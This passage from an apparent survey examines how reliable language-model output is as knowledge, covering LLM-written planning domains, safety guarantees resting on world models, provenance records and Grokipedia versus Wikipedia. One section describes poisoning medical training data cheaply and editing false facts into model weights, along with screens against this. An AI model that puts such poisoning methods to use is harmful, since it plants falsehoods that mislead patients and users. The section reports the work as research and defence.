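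Of GPT-4's 59 errors, 56 were factual. The other three were in syntax, not counting simple slips that scripts sent straight back to it. In one factual error, the action for picking up an object ignored the possibility that something else was stacked on top, which allows plans that fail in a real kitchen. In another, the action for slicing food required the food to be on a cutting board and directly on a piece of furniture at the same time. This is impossible, so the planner can't find any plan that involves slicing.

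A validator reported the syntax errors, and people described the factual ones in English. GPT-4 then corrected the PDDL. Fixing the 56 factual errors took 59 messages, because one person had to repeat a point and GPT-4 twice introduced a new error. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not correct all the errors even with this help.

Guan and colleagues then tried 27 household tasks and 21 delivery tasks.

| Planner | Household | Deliveries |
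|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with up to eight rounds of feedback from a validator that used the corrected model | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward, a standard planning program, with the corrected model | 95% | 100% |

Fast Downward failed only when GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal. GPT-4 planned badly even with an English description of every action, because it kept overlooking preconditions. These results show that a corrected model is far more useful to a planning program than to the language model that wrote it. None of the three methods used the uncorrected model, so how much the corrections contributed is unknown.

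Even a correct plan can be unwelcome. The planner Fast Downward sometimes put an unused knife on the toaster, which no rule prohibited. Guan and colleagues expect people to miss some errors when they first read a model, because they may not think of a constraint until they see a plan that breaks it. They also warn that a reviewer may certify a wrong model as correct.

### Plans that work only in the model

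In *SPAR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had language models write planning domains for 30 kinds of drone task. With the best method, a planner found plans for 95.19 percent of 270 problems. A plan found in a generated domain may not work in the correct one, so the researchers also ran the generated plans in the correct domains and ran correct plans in the generated domains.

Correct plans ran in the generated domains more often than generated plans ran in the correct domains. We would expect this if the generated domains were too permissive, since a missing precondition allows faulty plans without blocking correct ones. Invented structure can also cause planning errors, as the extra bids did in the game models Djaffal and colleagues tested.

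Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, combine the two tests into one score:

score = ½ × (share of correct plans that run in the generated domain + share of generated plans that run in the correct domain)

Suppose a generated kitchen domain omits the fact that frying prawns leaves traces in the oil. All the correct plans still run in it, but only two of ten plans generated from it happen to include the necessary oil change. The score is the average of the two shares, ½ × (1 + 0.2) = 0.6, and the gap between them suggests that the domain is too permissive.

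GPT-5-mini averaged 54 percent on eight domains without feedback and up to 72 percent with it. The number of perfect scores rose from 17 out of 160 to at most 35. The feedback was either a correct plan that failed in the generated domain or a landmark (a set of actions, at least one of which every working plan must include). Both kinds of feedback came from the correct domain, so someone had to know part of the answer already.

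Feedback from a planner can help a lot when an error prevents planning. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), using this feedback to repair files raised the planner's success rate on delivery problems from about 13 to 78 percent. The files had parsed but lacked, for example, facts about which places were connected. Like a reachability test, planner feedback doesn't detect missing preconditions.

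Test plans can expose such errors. A user supplies some plans that should work and some that should fail, and a program changes the planning model until it gives the right result for each. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) found that the best language model reached an F1 of 0.87 on this task, compared with 0.49 for a conventional repair program. However, its repaired domains passed only 82 percent of the tests on average, and 6 percent in one domain. Even when the prompt included the test plans, the best result was 92 percent.

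*LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025), a survey of about 80 papers, criticises the usual practice of generating a single domain, which may lack necessary constraints, and recommends generating several candidates. Comparing candidates can expose a constraint that only some of them include, but not one that they all omit.

### Hard and soft use

A system makes hard use of a statement if it treats it as a constraint that no data can change, and soft use if it treats it as a suggestion that data can overrule. For example, a statement with a 95 percent probability has odds of 19 to 1. If a laboratory then gets a result that is 100 times more likely when the statement is false than when it is true, the odds become 19 to 100 and the probability falls to 16 percent. A system that had stored the statement as certain would keep it regardless of the result.

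Elicited priors are soft, especially when the data determine their weight, and so were the rules in Srinivasan and Menzies' software-tuning search.

In several experiments, researchers added known errors to measure their harm. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 examples of corrected moves before it planned routes through 100 mazes. When all the corrections were right, 57 percent of its plans used only legal moves. When half the corrections were randomly wrong, 36 percent did. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, a strong language model, supplied the corrections instead of an exact program, 35 percent did, about the same as when half were wrong.

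*SCPRM* (2026) found a similarly gradual decline when it corrupted 10 to 50 percent of the patterns used to train a model that scores paths through a knowledge base, and the decline was smaller for larger models.

Conventional logical reasoners are less tolerant of errors. A few contradictions in an otherwise sound knowledge base can make them stop altogether, as Kamdem Teyou, Friedrichs and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Reasoning for Robust Instance Retrieval in SHOIQ*. Their own reasoner learns a numerical representation of every entity and relation, estimates a probability for each triple, and accepts those above a threshold. When they added random false statements to the knowledge base or removed true ones, it gave better answers than the conventional reasoners. But it can also reject a true triple that is in the knowledge base. For example, it might reject the triple stating that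 a brown sauce contains anchovies if most similar sauces contain no fish.

Random errors are probably easier to tolerate than a language model's errors. A random error often conflicts with the rest of the data, but a common misconception may fit everything else in the model's output.

Errors can also spread when a question takes several steps. To find where a film's director was born, a system first finds the director and then the birthplace, so a wrong director leads to the wrong town. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026, *Don't Worry About Quality*) studied this in knowledge bases that language models had extracted from documents. Typical errors were reversed or overly general relations, facts attached to the wrong entity, missing links and dropped conditions such as dates. With LightRAG, an existing search method, F1 on one set of questions was 4.8 percent using a knowledge base built by a very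 small model and 28.2 percent using one built by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Their remedy is to check each step before taking the next. The system turns its scores for the candidate answers into probabilities and calculates an effective number of candidates:

N = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared probabilities)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, N is about 1.2, so there is one clear favourite. With three equal probabilities, N is 3. If N is above a set limit, the system consults the original documents instead of building on any of the candidates. Its performance stayed stable when the researchers deliberately added errors. With closed-book knowledge, there are no original documents to consult, so the builder would have to find outside evidence.

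Accurate knowledge doesn't guarantee correct answers if a language model does the reasoning. *NoisyCausal* (2026), which tests the effect of changing one arrow in a causal graph, reports that a model given the correct graph answered only 85 percent of the questions correctly.

Soft use works only if data arrive in time to correct errors and the harm they do is tolerable. In the kitchen, the observation that overrules "this sauce contains no fish" might be a guest's allergic reaction. The builder should therefore make allergen warnings hard constraints, and let the system clear a dish only when someone has checked the labels.

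### Rule bases for energy and law

The consequences of an error differ greatly between two recent rule bases. In *Knowledge Engineering With Large Language Models*, Ioshchikhes, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) built an expert system to find wasted energy on a foam-panel production line. People chose two indicators, the shares of time and energy that each machine uses unproductively, and wrote nine rules, such as "if both shares are high, the machine has high priority". Phi-3-mini, a small model running on a local computer, turned these into Python code and proposed the membership functions, which define how far a number counts as "low", "medium" or "high".

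A program checks that the code compiles and contains the required functions, and replaces it with a standard template if it doesn't compile. An engineer reviews the rest. In the case study, the system gave its highest priority, 0.9 out of 1, to a fan that had used 756 kilowatt-hours unproductively in a week. Ioshchikhes and colleagues call the model a proof of concept and don't report how often its code or proposals were right.

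The published results contain a possible error that such a check can't catch. They list the unproductive share of time as 0.2 percent, but 41 of 168 hours is 24 percent. This may be only a labelling mistake, but if the program used 0.2 where the membership functions needed 24, it would treat a quarter of the week as almost nothing. Even then, an engineer would probably just inspect the wrong machine first, so the system could be fit for this use despite some errors.

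Errors in legal rules can deprive someone of their freedom. Billi, Pisano and Sanchi (2024), in *Fighting the Knowledge Representation Bottleneck with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write Prolog rules about when an EU country may refuse to surrender someone under a European Arrest Warrant. All the rules ran. Of the 27 conditions GPT-4o wrote, 23 were also in the expert's version. Two conditions were redundant, and two were negative where the expert's were positive. A missing fact could satisfy a negative condition and so make a ground for refusal appear to apply.

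One ground for refusing a warrant applies to people who live in the country that receives it, if that country undertakes to carry out the sentence itself. GPT-4o made the undertaking a separate condition, though the expert had considered it implicit. When the researchers asked it to revise this condition, it wrote a list of placeholders named "offence1", "offence2" and "offence3", with a comment that the user should replace them. The code is valid Prolog, but unless someone replaces the placeholders, no real offence will match and the system will never report this ground for refusal. Billi and colleagues consider continuous human supervision essential.

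### Guarantees that depend on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. In this approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

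The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that a kitchen robot will never serve fish to a guest with a fish allergy. If the world model leaves out the fryer shared by fish and chips, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover the risk that the chips contain traces of fish. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank world models by how much safety they would provide.

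| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human specialists have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
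| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

They suggest that language models could write the world model as a program, which would put it at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They expect accurate prediction to be one of the main difficulties.

If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

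(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has a 0.1 percent chance of error, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is only 37 percent. Raising that chance to 99 percent requires an error probability of about one in 100,000 per step, and showing this by testing alone would take roughly 300,000 independent steps without an error.

The average error rate from an audit may also be too low for ε. A planner searches for plans that use few steps or resources, and skipping a necessary oil change makes a plan shorter. Errors that permit shortcuts are therefore likely to affect the chosen plan more often than a random sample would suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with safety specifications, where a measure that usually tracks harm can stop tracking it once a system optimises for that measure.

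One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Proponents reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

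The last point is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them true. The argument from dangerous AI shows at most that an accurate model could exist, perhaps in a form nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They propose listing a range of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. In the kitchen, the verifier could approve the chips only if they are safe whether or not the cook has changed the oil.

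Later results on planning suggest that auditors will still have a lot of work to do. Even with feedback from the correct domain, GPT-5-mini usually failed to produce one that matched it, and those domains were tiny compared with a hospital or a power grid. The full specialist audit that level 3 requires is also slow, and reviewers miss errors.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want to monitor the system while it runs. If observations contradicted the world model, a simpler backup would take over and bring the system to a safe state. A kitchen could test a portion of chips for prawn protein every day and take chips off the menu after a positive result. The test would catch the missing fryer, though possibly only after some guests had eaten the chips.

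## Provenance: why a model's statement is not a curated fact

Provenance is a record of where a statement came from, who or what produced it, and when. If a kitchen's daily test finds prawn protein in the chips, someone needs that record to find the entry that allowed the chips and any other entries from the same source. A statement from closed-book elicitation has almost no provenance.

### What curation adds to a true sentence

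Suppose the kitchen system holds the entry `contains(worcestershire_sauce, fish)` twice, once because the cook read the label and once because a language model stated it. Both entries are true, but only the cook's is curated knowledge, which means an accountable person selected it, gave a source and will correct it if necessary.

The difference matters when, for example, the kitchen switches brands, because some manufacturers make Worcestershire sauce without anchovies. The builder can see from the cook's entry which bottle it describes and when the cook read the label, and a guest who doubts the entry can ask the cook to look again. But nobody knows which brand or year the model's entry describes, and asking the model again only produces another statement of the same kind.

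A curated entry can still be false, for example if a cook misreads a label, but other people can repeat the check and correct the mistake.

### Do a model's statements inherit authority?

A builder relies on four premises when arguing that models' statements inherit the authority of encyclopedias, textbooks and journals because the models learned from them.

1. The training text was curated. Only some of it was. Training collections mix journals and encyclopedias with web pages that anyone can write, and the developers of leading models rarely publish a full list.
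2. The statement came from the curated part. Every training text adjusts the same parameters, so normally nobody can trace a statement to one document, and a model asked for its source may invent one.
3. The model repeats its source correctly. In GPTKB 1.0, the river Elbe appears under five names. Hu and colleagues found that three of the entries give its length as 1,094 kilometres and two as 1,091. At least two of the five therefore disagree with any reference work that gives a single length.
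4. A correct copy has the same authority as the original. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found the phrase "Commissioned on 1996" in Wikipedia's article on an Indian power station. The same mistake appears, without credit to Wikipedia, in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model Grok. If a Wikipedia editor corrects the original, the copy stays wrong.

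A model does not inherit the authority of curated text, even if it copies the text perfectly, because a reference work's authority comes partly from the people who keep correcting it. It is still reasonable to claim that a model trained on good sources is more likely to be correct. That claim concerns average accuracy, which a builder can measure, but it does not provide a source for any particular entry.

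Human experts also learned from books and often can't name the page, yet people trust them. Unlike a model, a specialist who approves a rule puts their name to it and can answer questions about it later. Even so, Wikipedia doesn't accept an expert's word alone, and its "No Original Research" policy asks editors to rely on published sources.

### Planted falsehoods

Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add to a model's training text. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested the consequences in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. They used AI to generate 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. They planted misinformation in the Pile, a popular training collection that includes medical literature, and compared models trained on the altered text with models trained on the original.

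*If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, by Tangermann, describes a test in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation. The change took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the usual medical tests, so a builder who chose a model by its test scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

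The increase is modest and occurred with adversarial prompts, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The researchers also put the articles directly into the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how many would get past a developer's filters. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, says an attacker might try hiding fake articles in the invisible code of web pages at the time of a scheduled crawl.

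The attack would probably stay cheap for larger models. If its success depends on the share of poisoned text, attacking a training set of ten trillion tokens would take 200,000 articles and cost about $500. Propagandists can also poison training data by filling websites with articles meant for crawlers. These sites don't need human readers, and repeating a claim across many of them makes it look widely accepted.

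Planted claims can get past random audits, rewording tests and comparisons between models. Alber and colleagues defend against them by checking a model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a knowledge base of medical relations. Their screen caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content with an F1 of 85.7 percent, which implies that about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. The screen also depends on the graph being built independently of the model. If a builder filled the graph with statements from the poisoned model, the planted claim would match the graph and pass the screen.

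An attacker with access to a model can insert false facts without poisoning its training text. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) wrote false medical facts directly into a model's parameters, and the errors spread to related answers. A builder who downloads an open model should therefore record exactly which file it was and who supplied it.

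### Old facts and new versions

Some statements were true when written but have since become false. In GPTKB 1.0, mentions of years drop sharply after 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. If a manufacturer changed a recipe after that, the training data can't include the change, and the triple has no date to show readers that it may be outdated.

Hu and colleagues suggest updating such a knowledge base by repeating the whole crawl with a newer model, because nobody knows in advance which entries have changed. But a new run changes other entries too. When they asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 runs gave about 21 triples each. Those runs contained 79 different triples, and the average triple appeared in only 14 of the 52 runs, though some triples were paraphrases of one another.

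If the new version of the kitchen's file omits "contains fish", the builder can't tell whether the recipe changed, the new model lacks the fact, or the old model would also have left it out on a second try. Running the old model again might settle this, but Hu and colleagues warn that providers sometimes withdraw closed models. The stored file may then be the only evidence of what the model stated. If the model is open, the builder can keep a copy of it.

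### Circularity

Circularity arises when statements from a model enter reference works, and developers or builders then use those works to train and check models. Suppose a model wrongly states that a regional brown sauce contains no fish. A website publishes the claim in a generated article, and an encyclopedia editor cites the article. The next model learns the claim from both pages. A builder who checks that model's answer against the web finds two sources that support it, but both repeat the first model's mistake, and nobody has checked the sauce's ingredients.

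AI-generated pages are already among Wikipedia's sources. The French news site Next identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as heavily AI-generated. Wikipedia contains more than 30,000 references and footnotes to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). Generated articles can be accurate, but a Wikipedia citation no longer guarantees that a person wrote the source.

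Chatbots in turn cite AI-generated reference works. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, refer to a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia. The Grokipedia citations appeared most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. These figures don't track individual false statements, so it is unknown how often one passes from a model into a reference work and then into a chatbot's answer.

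A builder can reduce the risk by using evidence that no model could have influenced. For a fact that doesn't change, such as what tahini is made from, a cookbook printed before 2020 is enough. For a current recipe, the builder needs the label or a laboratory test.

### Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and by August 2026 it had over six million. Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded nearly all of the first version. Some 56 percent of its articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Grokipedia is therefore a poor test of what a model knows by itself, but a good test of what happens to curated text when a model takes over the editing.

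The sources changed for the worse. Triedman and Mantzarlis used the ratings that Wikipedia's editors give to often-discussed sources.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations of "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles that cite a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

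These ratings favour Wikipedia because its own editors wrote them, and Triedman works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia organisation. But Wikipedia also does better on ratings from outside experts, with high-scoring sites supplying 27.4 percent of its citations, compared with 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's.

The subject of a biography can check some of its facts better than anyone else. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026), a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports finding 32 errors in a 5,600-word Grokipedia article about himself that was labelled "fact-checked by Grok". Only seven were pure inventions. A second article merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors, but he thought it dwelt on trivial events and lacked criticism of his work. He also found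 that Grokipedia was good at finding details that Wikipedia lacks.

One man's biography is too small a sample to estimate the whole encyclopedia's error rate, but larger comparisons are also unfavourable to Grokipedia. On 1,000 topics with heavily edited Wikipedia articles, Saeed and Razniewski found their own model-written articles more factual than Grokipedia's. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), four language models judged more of Grokipedia's articles about members of governments to be biased than of Wikipedia's, though these models may have political leanings themselves.

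Readers can also suggest corrections to Grokipedia through a form. At first they got a decision in about three minutes, and the system accepted 76.5 percent of factual edits. DiResta and Robertson found that these decisions stopped without announcement around April 24, 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including one to add that SpaceX had gone public in June. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

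Grokipedia's log of past decisions had become unreliable too. A mass rewrite in March apparently broke the links between suggestions and the passages they addressed, and the site then listed many accepted edits as rejected. Nine of ten accepted edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales were marked as rejected, although the article seemed to include them. Wikipedia's edit history and the arguments behind it are public, so a reader can see who changed a sentence and can object to the change. Grokipedia's readers depended on an automated reviewer, and when it stopped, nobody was publicly responsible for handling the corrections they suggested.

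### What Wikipedia allows

On March 20, 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia accepted a rule against using language models to generate or rewrite articles, because such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that editors had been overwhelmed by problems with generated text. The earlier rule had banned only new articles generated from scratch (Adair 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

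Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions to the ban. Editors may use a model to suggest basic improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one for translation. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reports that the ban was still in force in October.

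The Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) adds that translators must know both languages and check the result, and that whoever adds a text is responsible for it. The rule doesn't forbid using a model to find reliable sources, so an editor can read a source the model suggests and then write the sentence themselves.

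A builder can likewise treat a model's statements as leads to check. Even with a ban on generated writing, an editor can cite a generated news site in good faith, so editors still have to examine the sources.

### Errors, gaps and costs of curated knowledge

Curated works are a flawed standard. More than a fifth of the Wikipedia articles in Triedman and Mantzarlis' comparison cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable. Saeed and Razniewski note that Wikipedia leans towards Western subjects and underrepresents the Global South. Models can fill some gaps. GPTKB 1.0 has 84,000 triples about art styles and 24,000 about people's hobbies, and Wikidata has no relation for either.

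Building a knowledge base from a model is also far cheaper. GPTKB 1.0 cost $3,500 and contains about 33 million correct triples, so Hu and colleagues put the cost at about $0.0001 per correct triple. They compare this with a 2018 estimate of $2 to $6 per triple for knowledge bases built by hand and $0.01 to $0.15 for automated ones. On these figures, building by hand costs at least 20,000 times as much per triple.

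That comparison leaves out the cost of checking. The 33 million true triples are mixed in with about 68 million others, and the builder doesn't know which are which. Suppose a checker earns $30 an hour and takes 24.6 seconds per triple, the time experts needed for a link in the medical audit by Martinelli and colleagues. Each check then costs about 20 cents. If 31 percent of the triples are confirmed as true, the cost per confirmed triple is

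$0.205 ÷ 0.31 ≈ $0.66

With an accuracy of 94.5 percent, as in GPTKB 2.0, the cost falls to about $0.22. Both figures are still well below $2, so starting from a model's draft can cut the cost by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 30, but nearly all the remaining cost is human labour. Obscure facts would take longer to check, and keeping the entries up to date adds a further cost.

In the kitchen example, the 17 hours of label reading would cost roughly $500 at the same wage, or 7 cents per answer. The cook would then have curated the whole knowledge base, and the model's draft would be useful mainly for catching the cook's mistakes.

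### What to store with each statement

The builder should store provenance with each statement, because one file can mix checked and unchecked entries. *Representing vaccine misinformation using ontologies* uses nanopublications, which package a single triple with information about it. This format lets researchers store false claims, such as that vaccines cause autism, labeled as misinformation. A reasoning system must then read the label as well as the triple, or it will treat the false claim as a fact.

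The invented record below concerns a false answer in the kitchen system, before and after the cook checks it.

| Field | When generated | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Worcestershire sauce does not contain fish | Same |
| Model and version | Model A, March 2026 version | Same |
| Prompt | Allergen question, fourth wording | Same |
| Date generated | 11 May 2026 | Same |
| Evidence | None | Photo of the label, which lists anchovies |
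| Reviewer and date | None | Head cook, 20 May 2026 |
| Status | Unchecked | Withdrawn, replaced by entry 932 |

The model's explanation doesn't belong in the evidence field, because it comes from the same source as the statement. The system may use an unchecked entry to warn a guest, but not to declare a dish safe.

Withdrawing the entry takes more than changing one line.

1. The cook marks the entry as withdrawn and gives the reason, but doesn't delete it. After a deletion, the next run of the model could add the same mistake again, and nobody would recognise it. Wikidata's editors can similarly mark a statement as deprecated and leave it in place.
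2. The cook adds the correct entry, with the label as its evidence. Until that exists, the system answers "unknown" instead of "no fish".
3. A script finds every answer that relied on the withdrawn entry, such as the advice that the Welsh rarebit was safe, and recalculates it. This works only if the system stores which entries it used for each answer. The restaurant can then warn any guests who received the wrong advice.
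4. The script finds other "does not contain" answers about sauces from the same model and prompt, and returns them to "unchecked" unless someone has already compared them with a label.

The builder should also keep earlier versions of every record. Otherwise, a later change can turn "accepted" into "rejected" without a trace, as happened in Grokipedia's log. A complete record can still be wrong if the reviewer approved the entry without reading the label. A photo of the label in the evidence field lets a second person check the reviewer's work.
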